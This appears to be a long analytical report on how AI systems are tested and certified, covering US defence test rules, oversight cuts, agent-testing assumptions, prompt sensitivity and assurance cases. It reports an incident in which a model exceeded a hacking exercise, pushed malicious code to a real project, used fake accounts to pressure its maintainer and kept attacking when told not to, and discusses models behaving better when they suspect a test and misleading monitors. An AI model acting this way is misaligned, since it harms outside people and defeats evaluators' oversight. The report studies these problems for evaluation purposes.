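The only "explicit" rating depends on extra guidance from the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The core instructions require a test strategy but give much less detail on what counts as acceptable performance when a model's behaviour varies between runs or places. An office that overlooked the extra guidance might test the targeting aid like conventional software, by checking that a given input produces the expected output. It could then approve a model that recognises tanks in the desert but not in a forest.

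One analyst assigned all the study's ratings, and the study examined rules on paper, not the choices of a real programme office. Its list of principal documents also omits Manual 5000.101, which is binding and already requires hidden test data and triggers for new tests after fielding. The study also relies on an older instruction, although a newer one overrides its rules on operational testing wherever the two conflict, according to DAU's *DOT&E OT&E/LFT&E Instruction Overview* (2024). The rules for operational tests are therefore firmer than the study suggests. But the manual leaves the pass marks to others, so a programme office still needs help from elsewhere to set them.

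Even offices that find all the guidance may reach different answers. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney (2026), a US Navy officer, points out that each service's testers decide for themselves how large a sample they need and which attacks to try. If the Air Force approved software that predicts faults in aircraft engines, the Navy would not even have to read the evidence before testing a version for ships. A defence law signed in December 2025 told the defence department to set up a team by June 2026 to write common performance standards and test procedures for AI models.

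### The push for speed

In a memorandum of 9 January 2026 setting out the Department of War's AI strategy, Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). He listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement not set by law. It therefore cannot waive the operational tests that Congress requires, but it appears able to waive Manual 5000.101, which is the department's own rule.

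The memorandum also calls for the latest commercial models to reach military users within 30 days of public release. Courtney notes that security authorisation alone routinely takes three to six months or longer. The department could save some of that time by removing paperwork, but a new model also weakens the evidence from tests of the old one. If experts allow the targeting aid one serious error in 1,000 recommendations, testers need about 3,000 cases without a serious error under the 3/*n* rule, and they would have to run them again for each new model. A computer could replay stored cases overnight, but testing how operators respond to the new model would take much longer.

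The Department of War launched Agent Network, one of the strategy's seven leading projects, in June 2026. Its announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, says AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds. The department promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding, and says the network does not select or strike targets by itself.

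The announcement does not name the testers, the threats or the level of performance required. Existing documents may not supply these details either. If the agents use large language models, as the involvement of frontier AI companies suggests, neither the 2024 manual as issued nor the current guidebook on AI-enabled systems covers them. The guidebook on autonomous systems excludes decision aids, and a network that leaves the choice of target to a commander does not meet the definition of an autonomous weapon. Agent Network could therefore influence many decisions to use force without clearly falling under any of the four documents. The department may have written a demanding test plan for it, but outsiders can see only the promise made in the announcement.

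### Can the testers keep up?

DOT&E's latest annual report, from March 2026, covers weapons of all kinds. The office judged testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four, a split similar to that of the previous nine years. In some cases, ratings were poor because systems were fielded early without operational tests or because the version tested differed from the one troops received. The office lacked enough data for a full assessment in 10 of its 28 reports on individual systems.

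Where there was enough data, the results were often poor. DOT&E rated 4 of 11 systems effective, or 36 per cent, compared with 53 per cent over the previous nine years. It rated 3 of 13 suitable for use, or 23 per cent, compared with 48 per cent. It rated 6 of 12 able to survive attack, or 50 per cent, compared with 30 per cent. With so few systems, these changes may be due to chance, but the ratings show that operational tests continue to find serious faults in systems after years of development.

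The report's discussion of AI mainly lists what testers lack. They need more people who understand software integration and data analysis before they can measure the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems. They also need credible simulated ranges for autonomous systems and specialists in attacks that use AI. DOT&E plans to study which skills the department's testers have lost through recent staff cuts.

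Those cuts reduced DOT&E from 89 civilian positions in May 2025, when Hegseth ordered a reorganisation, to 30 in June. The number had risen to 45 by January 2026, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. DOT&E's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes to 173 within a year. Part of that drop came from merging entries, so it overstates the loss of oversight. But GAO found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

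Fast-track programmes receive the least oversight. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that by February 2026, DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on one rapid route. DOT&E staff warned that the services could use such routes to avoid tests required by law. Commanders can plan around a weakness only if they know about it. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) describes the danger as new weapons reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls".

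Former officials disagree about how much harm the cuts will do. *Test subject Pentagon cuts target ODOT&E* reports that some see promise in the reorganisation because weapons already go through many layers of testing. Others fear a loss of expertise that would bring back the failures Congress created the office to prevent. Removing layers could well save time without losing much information, but DOT&E is the layer that reports to Congress and does not answer to the programme manager, so its work is the hardest for the others to replace.

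### Fielding first and learning from users

The best argument for speed is that delays also get people killed. Hegseth said the department means to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". If the targeting aid would help troops find a missile launcher before it fires, every month of testing leaves them exposed. AI also improves so quickly that a model could be out of date by the end of a long approval process.

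Supporters add that users can find faults that testers miss. The January memorandum calls for giving operators AI, gathering their feedback "within days not years" and releasing updates faster than an enemy can adapt. DOT&E also wants to use data from early fielding and to combine contractor, developmental and operational tests. Fast fielding and sound evaluation can support each other if someone records the results and can stop the system when the results are bad.

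This approach catches only the errors that users notice. A clerk who asks a chatbot to draft a supply request will see a wrong part number and correct it. An officer who approves a recommended target may never learn that the building was a clinic, because nobody on the officer's side goes there to check, and the log would record a successful strike. Feedback from ordinary use is therefore least reliable for the decisions that can do the most harm.

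The choice of measures could make this worse. The memorandum tells officials to base future funding mainly on how much people use an AI system and how it affects missions. Heavy use may mean a tool is good, or that operators under pressure have stopped questioning it. A peacetime trial also reveals little about an enemy that is saving its best deception for a war.

Fielding a system quickly is easiest to defend when mistakes are visible and easy to reverse, as with most office work. Urgency may justify using a targeting aid before tests are complete if other people verify each target, but it doesn't justify removing the independent testers, because they are the ones who could tell commanders what remains unknown.

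### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began a war against Iran. Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system built by Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, too much reliance on AI and ignored warnings.

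Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so it is still unclear whether AI recommended the school as a target, what information the people approving the strike saw, and whether they had time to question it.

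The competing accounts could both be partly right, because software can work as designed and still contribute to a terrible mistake. Suppose a database still lists a building as a barracks three years after it became a school. A targeting aid that reports the record accurately has done what its designers intended. If testers use the same database as their answer key, they will mark the recommendation correct.

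To find this kind of fault, testers would have to compare the records with recent evidence from another source and run exercises with real operators, at wartime speed, in which some records are deliberately out of date. Manual 5000.101 requires testers to check whether users notice unexpected behaviour, but a recommendation based on an old record can look normal. So the exercises would also need to measure how often operators check the date of the information before they approve a strike.

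## Do test results carry over to use, and for how long?

Test results can go out of date. A targeting aid that passed its tests on accurate records, for example, can fail once those records are old. Suppose a company certifies its payment agent in March and still relies on the certificate in September. That is sensible only if the agent is the same one that testers examined, the invoices and attackers it encounters resemble those in the tests, and it behaves as it did when testers were watching.

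The company can check much of this for conventional accounting software by confirming that the program hasn't changed. But an AI agent can choose its own sources of information, remember earlier jobs and hand work to other agents, so its behaviour may change even if its version number doesn't.

### Eight assumptions behind the tests

Richard and colleagues looked for assumptions in established test methods. They screened 26 documents on AI-enabled and autonomous systems, focusing on US, UK and NATO practice, and extracted 240 testing practices, including metrics, protocols and required procedures. They also interviewed a dozen experts in military testing, defence procurement, frontier AI evaluation and military AI policy. They found eight assumptions in the descriptions of the methods and sorted them into four groups.

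| Group | What testers assume | How an agent weakens the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can divide behaviour into classes and test an example of each | With a choice of tools, the agent may handle similar requests through very different sequences of actions |
| Specifiability | They know the inputs in advance | The agent decides which databases, files or web pages to read, and may obey instructions it finds there |
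| Specifiability | The set of connected tools and systems is fixed | Someone adds a tool, or the agent delegates to a new helper agent, after certification |
| Stability | Repeated runs are independent samples of the same behaviour | Each step builds on the last and memory carries over between runs, so small variations can grow |
| Stability | Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Memory alters behaviour without any change to the software |
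| Stability | The goal stays fixed | The agent splits the goal into smaller ones, delegates some of them and changes its priorities as it works |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Each agent works from text that another agent has just written, which testers never saw |
| Supervisability | A person understands the system and has time to step in | Memory makes the agent harder to predict, and delegation gives its supervisor more to watch in less time |

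One of the paper's fictional command-and-control scenarios shows why classes of behaviour are hard to define. An agent recommends how to allocate units across a theatre of war. In one case, it moves a maintenance unit between two support areas. In another, it reassigns the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack begins, which leaves the force exposed when it is most vulnerable. A tester who sorts cases by type of action would class both as "reassign a unit" and might test only the harmless one.

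In another scenario, the problem is an agent's memory. The agent maintains a picture of the area around a group of naval ships. When one watch relieves another, it passes on what the sensors detected and what it inferred, without marking which is which, so the new officer may mistake an inference for a detection. Nobody has changed the software, so nothing prompts a new test. Freezing the agent's memory would remove the continuity the navy wanted the agent to provide.

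On delegation, Richard and colleagues cite an experiment with two language models. Attacks on either model alone succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, but a malicious user who combined the two obtained unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time. The experiment shows that good test results for each model don't guarantee that the combination is safe. The 43 per cent figure doesn't estimate how often ordinary teams of agents fail, because an attacker chose the combination.

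The paper is good evidence that published test methods depend on conditions that agents can break. It doesn't measure how often agents break those conditions in service, because the researchers ran no tests and inferred the weaknesses from descriptions of agents and methods. The interviewees came from the researchers' personal contacts. Classified programmes may already have dealt with some of the gaps.

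### Claims that tests can still support

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record can't support a broad claim about how a whole agentic system will behave. They think testers could support several narrower claims if the methods mature.

A certificate can claim that an agent is fit for a stated role under stated conditions. The idea comes from automated driving, where developers define the roads, speeds and weather a car can handle. Battlefield conditions are harder to define in advance, because an enemy will try to create ones that the definition left out. Bill payment is easier, since a company could limit its claim to invoices in English from 300 existing suppliers, handled with three named tools.

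Testers can also judge the whole sequence of an agent's actions instead of only the result. The payment agent might pay the right supplier, for example, but take the bank details from an unverified website, which is dangerous. Checking every step by hand is slow, so some developers use a language model as the judge. In one study, changing an agent's written reasoning while leaving its actions alone raised the judges' false-positive rates by up to 90 per cent. Richard and colleagues, who cite the study, consider such judges better suited to exploration and to sorting cases for review than to certification.

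A third kind of claim depends less on the model, because separate software can check each high-consequence action against a rule and block any that break it. For example, a short program could refuse any payment to an account that staff have not verified. Testers could examine that program thoroughly, whereas they could only sample the agent's responses to fraudulent invoices. But the rule has to be precise, and an instruction such as "resolve disputes with suppliers fairly" is too vague.

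Finally, testers can measure how much an agent's behaviour varies between runs and claim that the variation stays within stated limits. Many of the methods behind all these claims have appeared only in preprints, and nobody has validated them in command and control. The researchers left supervisability for later work, so their narrower claims do not cover whether a human operator would catch the agent's mistakes.

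### Sensitivity to small changes in wording

Even a narrow claim can fail if trivial differences between the test and real use affect the result. Levy and Perl (2026) write in *Bounding the Black Box* that slight wording changes can flip a leading model's answer to a dangerous request between refusal and compliance "at rates of 5–20 percent". They cite an earlier paper that Perl co-wrote, but its experiment measured something different.

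In that experiment, *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) presented 160 dangerous requests from a published safety benchmark in 20 formats each. The requests stayed the same while the surrounding instructions changed slightly, for example from lower-case to capital letters. Another language model graded all 35,200 responses, and the researchers calculated a safety score for each model in each format. The gap between a model's highest and lowest scores was at least 5 percentage points for most models and reached 20 for one, Mixtral 8x7B.

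The published figure is therefore the gap between a model's scores in its best and worst formats, not how often its answers change between formats. The two can differ a good deal. If switching formats turns ten refusals into compliance and ten compliant answers into refusals, the score stays the same although 20 answers have changed. Two formats picked at random will also usually have closer scores than the best and worst of 20 formats.

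Nor were these leading models. The study covered 11 models with between 7 billion and 70 billion parameters:

- Qwen2-7B and Qwen3-8B
- Llama 3-8B and Llama 3.3-70B
- Ministral-8B and Mixtral 8x7B
- DeepSeek-V2-Lite
- Command-R
- Aya-Expanse-8B
- OLMo-2-13B
- Phi-4-mini

None of the tested models was among the strongest commercial models of 2025, and the results are weak evidence about the models that companies deploy at the end of 2026.

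Some of the gap could also be luck. If a model refused 90 per cent of requests in every format and each answer were an independent draw, the best and worst of 20 scores on 160 requests would typically differ by about 9 points. Stanovsky and colleagues used the same requests in every format, which reduces the role of chance, and compared the formats in pairs. For the median model, 11 of 45 pairs differed significantly, whereas chance would produce about two. So format does appear to affect these models' scores, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

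A certificate could then depend on how the tester happened to format the prompts. A model that refuses 95 per cent of harmful requests in one format and 85 per cent in another would meet a 90 per cent standard only in the first. Testers can deal with this by using many formats and requiring the worst score to meet the standard. The problem is larger for text that customers or attackers control than for instructions that the developer writes and keeps fixed.

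Stanovsky and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that regulators should not rely on benchmarks at all. They compare AI tests with crash tests. Engineers expect a car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h to withstand a slower one because they understand the physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of which changes to a prompt matter. They therefore want regulators to require audits of what systems do in practice and human oversight for high-risk uses. Their experiment is a strong argument against trusting one score from one format, but a weaker one against testing in general, since they found the problem by testing. Still, they are right that success on 20 formats can't guarantee success on the next one.

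Levy and Perl would keep certificates but make them more exact. Under their proposal, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs it covers. Testers then make random changes to sample inputs and calculate an upper limit on how often the system fails. The method assumes that certain confidence scores follow a bell curve or can be converted to one. Levy and Perl acknowledge that this assumption fails for large language models when the changes are to individual characters. Their method also excludes deliberate attacks, the problem they cite as its motivation, so it can't yet certify systems against them.

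### The UK institute's test of July 2026

Testers can vary the wording of a prompt more easily than they can hide that they are testing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had this problem while investigating an incident in its own laboratory.

In July 2026, UK AISI gave several models a hacking exercise. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic supplies only to selected organisations, had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute ran the exercise with internet access on and some safety filters off to learn what the models could do. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious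 code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The attack failed, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm.

The model had referred to its targets as "personas", so it might have thought they were part of the exercise. To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation with no internet connection. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue, and separately asked it whether an attack would be harmful and out of scope.

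After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that it would be. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. With a further section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that an attack would harm real people. An evaluator who only questioned these models would have recorded the right answers but learned little about how the models would act.

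Newer Claude models did better, and Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack in any of the replays. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that in Anthropic's own replays, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of runs, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. However, Järviniemi and colleagues noticed that Opus 5.5 also wrote more often in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test, and models that suspected this generally did not attack. They again found more of this awareness in recent Anthropic models in a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios.

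### Two ways to read a better result

These findings could mean that better training has made the newer models less willing to attack anyone, or that the newer models are better at recognising a test and behave well because of it.

The test result alone can't distinguish a model that has become safer from one that behaves better when it suspects a test. Suppose a model attacks in 2 per cent of tests. If training has made it safer, it may attack at about the same rate in use. But the same result could come from a model that never attacks when it suspects a test, attacks 20 per cent of the time when it doesn't, and was suspicious in 90 per cent of the test runs. If that model were suspicious in only 10 per cent of real tasks, it would attack in 18 per cent of them.

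The institute's researchers write that awareness "may be partially" responsible for the improvement, which allows for both causes. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) makes them sound less cautious by presenting the question as a disagreement between Anthropic and the institute.

Evaluators can compare runs where a model mentions that it may be in a test with runs where it doesn't. If the attack rate is equally low in both, better training becomes a more likely explanation than test awareness. But a model may suspect a test without mentioning it, and the scenarios that arouse suspicion may also differ from the rest in other ways, such as how tempting the attack is.

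A model that suspects it is in a simulation may take fewer risks because it believes evaluators are judging its conduct, but it may also take more because it believes nobody real can be hurt. Mythos 5 often justified its attack by reasoning, on poor grounds, that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project, although human programmers use such files too. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was so aware of being in a simulation that Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their replay results. Yet UK AISI had reported in September that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

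The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's output describes the situation as a simulation. Mythos 5's targets in July included real people, and some models produce such descriptions during ordinary use. Good behaviour deserves less weight when a model treats the situation as a possible test, because that may be why it behaves well.

The July results come from the institute's tests of Mythos 5 without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic includes in its general-release models, so nine runs in 43 is not an estimate of how often customers would see such behaviour. A certificate for the product would need tests with those safeguards on.

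### Realistic tests and repeated runs

Making tests more realistic may not prevent evaluation awareness, because models can pick up small clues. In April 2026, UK AISI described placing an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sealed-off computing environment. Despite the institute's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was.

Realistic tests can also be dangerous. An open internet connection made the July exercise more like real hacking, but it also let Mythos 5 reach real people. According to Anthropic, the institute no longer provides internet access as standard in its cyber tests. That makes the tests safer but may make them easier for a model to recognise as tests. Replays built from records of real work are a reasonable compromise, and so is running the agent in shadow mode, as the Vietnamese bank did. Neither is likely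 to include many rare attacks, so testers still have to add some.

Testers also need an accurate record of the test conditions. Anthropic found four incidents in which an evaluation partner told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, although a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet. A report based on the intended set-up would have described the test conditions incorrectly.

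An agent may also behave well in one run and badly in the next, which repeated runs can reveal. Mythos 5 attacked in 12 per cent of the runs in which it was told not to. At that rate, a tester would have an 88 per cent chance of seeing no attack in one run and a 28 per cent chance of seeing none in ten. Richard and colleagues advise testers to keep the model version, configuration, tools and starting memory the same in each run, to measure the system's normal variation. They cite an analysis in which the reported effects of seven out of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the variation between runs.

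More runs reduce sampling error, but they don't correct a fault that all the runs share. For example, if the model recognises a scenario as a test, a thousand runs will give a precise estimate of how it behaves in tests, but it may behave differently in use.

### Changes after approval

Updates are the most visible change. A developer may replace the language model inside an agent, or correct one fault in its instructions and introduce another, as Waymo appears to have done with the software that drove past school buses. Adding a tool can matter just as much. If the company connects its payment agent to staff calendars, the test results for false invoices don't show how the agent will handle attacks through meeting invitations.

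New users can change the failure rate even when nobody touches the agent. Levy and Perl express a system's total failure rate as a weighted sum:

total failure rate ≈ ω₁p₁ + ω₂p₂ + … + ωₖpₖ

Here pᵢ is the failure rate under condition i, and ωᵢ is how often that condition occurs. Suppose the payment agent mishandles 0.2 per cent of printed invoices and 5 per cent of handwritten ones, and 2 per cent of invoices are handwritten. Its total failure rate is 0.98 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 5, or about 0.3 per cent. If a subsidiary starts to use the agent and the handwritten share rises to 30 per cent, the total becomes 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 5, or about 1.6 per cent, so the agent no longer meets a standard of 1 per cent.

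Testers could work this out without new tests only if they had reported the two rates separately, not just the total. Levy and Perl say that a material shift in conditions immediately invalidates the certified failure rate, which is a good reason to also publish the rate for each condition.

Memory is harder to handle because it changes a little with every job. According to Richard and colleagues, established practice ties new tests to declared software releases and has no method for a system whose behaviour has drifted without a new release.

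### Monitoring, expiry dates and retesting

Some evidence can come only from the system in use. Most existing monitors track changes in the inputs, such as a rise in handwritten invoices. Richard and colleagues want monitors to track the agent's behaviour too, including which tools it uses and in what order. In one study they cite, monitors whose thresholds adapted to recent behaviour detected unsafe actions, shifting goals and other anomalies faster than monitors with fixed thresholds. But an adaptive threshold can adjust to a slow decline and fail to flag it, so they recommend keeping a fixed reference as well.

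An agent's explanations can also mislead a monitor that reads them. Järviniemi and colleagues describe an earlier incident in which Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions seem justified. For the payment agent, an alert whenever money goes to a new account would be more dependable than a review of the agent's stated reasons.

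One way to detect the effects of memory is to keep a "frozen twin", a copy of the agent as testers certified it. Staff periodically give both versions the same sample of recent invoices. If the twin refers an invoice to a person and the working agent pays it, the likely cause is something the agent has accumulated since March. Variation between runs could also explain a single difference, so staff need to repeat the comparison. They also have to decide which version was right, since some of what the agent has learned may be useful. Richard and colleagues propose the twin as a candidate method but report no trial of it in command and control.

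An expiry date limits how long a certificate stays valid after a change that nobody noticed. Tuan and Sanyal's certificates for business agents lapse after a set time, and AIUC-1 has a schedule for retesting. The case for expiry dates rests more on logic than on evidence, because no study cited here compares different intervals. An expiry date can also come too late, since a certificate valid until December gives no protection against a faulty update in October.

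For that reason, a certificate should also list the changes that end it early. Richard and colleagues draw on aviation and nuclear power for models of reopening an approval when a system's behaviour changes, and on US medical device guidance, which lets a manufacturer agree a limited range of modifications in advance. They also recommend reopening the approval of a whole team of agents whenever a member joins or the structure changes, since testing the new agent alone reveals little about how the team will behave.

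The payment agent's certificate might include these triggers:

| Change | Evidence that may still hold | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New language model | Tests of the separate program that blocks unverified accounts | Everything that depends on the agent's own behaviour |
| New tool, such as a calendar | Results for invoices, if a sample of repeat tests shows no change | Attacks through the new tool, alone and combined with invoices |
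| New group of users | Failure rates for each kind of invoice already tested | The total, recalculated for the new mix, and any new kind of invoice |
| Working agent and frozen twin disagree more than an agreed amount | Results for the twin | The working agent with its current memory |

The "agreed amount" in the last row is the hardest entry to fill in. If it is too small, ordinary variation will repeatedly trigger retests, and if it is too large, the agent may drift a long way before anyone acts. Richard and colleagues call this calibration one of the main unresolved issues. Until there is better evidence, a company can measure before approval how much the agent varies between runs, set the agreed amount just outside that range, and adjust it as records from real use accumulate.

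## What does approval need beyond a passing score?

Suppose the payment agent's developers have repaired it, and it now meets all four of its standards. The company's finance director still has to decide whether to let it pay real bills. A passing score is enough only if several other things are true, and the tests can't establish most of them.

### From a score to an approval

The strongest argument for approving the agent on its results has five premises:

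1. The agent met the experts' standard in the tests.
2. A system that meets the standard poses an acceptable risk in the situations tested.
3. The tests covered enough of the serious dangers that the rest add little risk.
4. The agent will do about as well in service, for as long as the approval lasts.
5. The finance director may accept the remaining risk on behalf of everyone exposed to it.

If all five are true, the director may approve the agent. The score is direct evidence only for the first.

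Whether the standard marks an acceptable risk depends partly on what would happen without the agent. An agent that obeys one planted instruction in 200 may be tolerable if fraudsters fool the accounts clerks more often than that, but intolerable if they never do. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, a proposal written largely by US Department of Defense staff, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) assume that no system is free of risk. They ask whether the known risks, and the gaps in people's understanding of them, fit the operation's needs and the organisation's tolerance for risk. A panel can't judge that fit if it sets a pass mark without knowing how the system will be used.

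A risk can go untested even when every test team does its job. In one example from Kapusta and colleagues, security testers check a system for familiar software flaws and a safety board checks that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable. Neither checks whether a doctored image could make the robot move dangerously, so the robot passes both reviews. The payment agent's security team might likewise test its response to planted instructions while the accounts team tests its arithmetic. Both teams could then miss a forged invoice that contains no instructions, only a plausible new account number.

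Test results may also fail to carry over to deployment, because a model can behave differently when it recognises a test or because the test covered a different task. Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions in Utah, told state regulators that the system had matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2 per cent of 500 urgent care cases, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. But renewing a long-term prescription is a different task from planning urgent care. The system has to notice, for instance, that a patient who feels well is overdue for a blood test.

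Better testing can do least to support the premise about authority. The finance director has the authority to risk the company's own money, but the agent's mistakes can also harm suppliers. If it sends a payment to a fraudster, the real supplier may be unable to pay its staff that month, and if it leaks a supplier's prices, the supplier loses business. Promising compensation doesn't give the company permission to expose suppliers to these risks. That permission might come from the suppliers, through their contracts, or from a public body with the legal power to decide for them.

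### A risk score of 0.18

These premises are easy to overlook, as a published example shows. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and sets out the kinds of reasoning that a safety case can use. Its example of statistical reasoning is a new AI system for analysing processes. The organisation's risk limit is 0.25. Testing and field data put the system's risk score at 0.18, so the system "is considered acceptable for deployment".

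The example leaves out what the score measures. If it is a failure rate, the number of runs matters. Nine failures in 50 runs would give a rate of 0.18 with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.10 to 0.31, which extends well past the limit of 0.25. Ninety failures in 500 runs would give the same rate with an interval from about 0.15 to 0.22, entirely below the limit. The example also omits what happens when the system fails, who chose the limit, and whether the people affected had any say.

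Lee and colleagues meant the three-line version to illustrate one kind of reasoning, and they state that no single kind is enough. Under their fuller pattern for thresholds, developers should justify each limit, decide in advance how to combine results, account for uncertainty and obtain an independent review, but an organisation in a hurry could still copy the short version and skip these steps.

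Lee and colleagues do better in their longer case study, a government pilot in which an AI model replaced one of the two people who score suppliers' bids for contracts. Because nobody knows the "correct" score for a bid, they compared the new arrangement with the old one on 200 synthetic bids. Inconsistency between reviewers was 2.8 per cent for a person and the AI, and 3.0 per cent for two people, so they concluded that the new process was no worse.

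This comparison at least shows what the AI is replacing. However, if the percentages are shares of bids, the difference is less than one bid in 200. Agreement is also a limited measure of quality, because if the AI and the human reviewer both favour well-written bids over good ones, they will agree more often and make the same mistakes.

### What an assurance case adds

An assurance case would make the finance director's missing premises explicit and attach evidence to each. Part of one for the payment agent might look like this:

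| Claim | Evidence | Why the evidence supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't pay an unverified account | Inspection and tests of the separate program that checks accounts | Every payment passes through the program, which blocks any account not on the verified list |
| It obeys fewer than 0.5 per cent of planted instructions | Test runs with a confidence limit | The runs are independent, and experienced attackers wrote them |
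| Invoices in service resemble those in the tests | A random sample of last year's invoices | The company's suppliers and their formats have changed little since |
| Developers have removed the fault that made it obey footnotes | Logs of the failures, and repeat tests after the repair | The logs point to one cause, and the failures stopped when developers removed it |
| The remaining risk is acceptable to those who bear it | Suppliers' contracts, a compensation fund and a signed decision | Suppliers agreed to the arrangement, and a named person answers for it |

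The rows rely on different kinds of reasoning, which can fail in different ways. The claim about unverified accounts follows with certainty if every payment passes through the program, so a reviewer should look for ways a payment could bypass it. The claim about footnotes rests on inferring the most plausible explanation, which Lee and colleagues call abductive reasoning, so a reviewer should ask whether another fault could have produced the same logs. No number of test runs would support the last claim.

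Kapusta and colleagues define a system as "assured" only when the relevant stakeholders have enough confidence in the main claim about it and have accepted the case for that claim. A system that passed every test is therefore not yet assured if the people who must rely on it haven't accepted the case. Keeping the status also takes continued work, including new checks after a change.

### Can a developer write the case to order?

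A developer who wants approval can choose the claims, select the evidence and write an argument that reaches the conclusion they need. Some of the example arguments in Lee and colleagues' paper show how. In one, a system is acceptable because it follows "our safety framework" and no system that follows the framework poses unacceptable risks. If the developer wrote the framework, the second claim is what a sceptic doubts. In another, a new language model counts as safe because it does at least as well on safety benchmarks as ChatGPT and Gemini, which assumes that those models are safe and that the benchmarks measure safety.

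The tidy structure of a safety case can make its argument more persuasive than it deserves to be, but it also makes the argument easier to challenge. A reviewer can do little with a bare score of 0.18, but can point to the row about suppliers' consent and ask to see the contracts. The structure helps little unless the case is reviewed by someone other than its writers who has access to the evidence, has no stake in the answer and can refuse approval.

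Developers can reduce the problem by setting the claims and pass marks before testing, and by paying a separate team to argue against approval. Outsiders can check whether the review process has ever rejected a system. If it hasn't, it may have seen only good systems, but it may also be a formality. In its 2026 *Response to Consultation*, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) suggested that the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, publish a case in which a bank restricted, delayed or rejected an AI system for lack of evidence.

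### Three working arrangements

AIUC certifies commercial agents under its own standard, AIUC-1. Utah allows AI systems to prescribe medicines under supervision, and OpenAI reviews its own models before giving more people access to them. All three combine test results with other conditions, but different people make the decision in each case.

| | AIUC-1 | Utah's prescribing pilots | OpenAI's releases |
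|---|---|---|---|
| Who settles the standard | AIUC | The state's AI office and the licensing agency | OpenAI |
| Who checks performance | AIUC, with an outside auditor for policies and safeguards | Physicians, with reports to the state | OpenAI, with outside assessors on some questions |
| Who decides on deployment | The business that uses the agent | The state's AI office and the licensing agency | OpenAI |
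| What can stop or narrow it | Expiry after 12 months, or a failed audit | A missed benchmark, a serious incident or the end of the term | A safety review before each wider stage |

### AIUC-1 and insurance

AIUC, a start-up, launched its standard, AIUC-1, in 2025. According to Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, the standard has 51 requirements and 130 controls, half of them mandatory. They cover risks such as leaked data, planted instructions, invented facts and unauthorised actions. Certification usually takes four to eight weeks. The client first finds and fixes gaps in its safeguards. AIUC then attacks the working system with simulations based on real incidents, and an outside firm audits the evidence. Tests continue every quarter, with a full audit each year.

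Limebear works for ElevenLabs, which makes software for voice agents that handle customer service and sales calls. ElevenLabs reports that its agents underwent 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, "confirming their robustness for enterprise deployment". The certificate let the company get insurance against its agents' mistakes, such as giving a customer wrong information.

The announcement gives the number of tests but not the number of failures, the pass marks or the division of tests between categories. If the tests were spread evenly, each category would have about 417. Even if the agents passed all of them and the tests were independent, the failure rate in each category could still be as high as 0.7 per cent by the 3/*n* rule. If many tests were variations on a few templates, the limit would be higher. According to Limebear, certification produces pass and fail rates for each category,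 and the client receives a full report. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* (2025), a public entry for another certified company, gives the version of the standard, the date and a description of the scheme, but no results.

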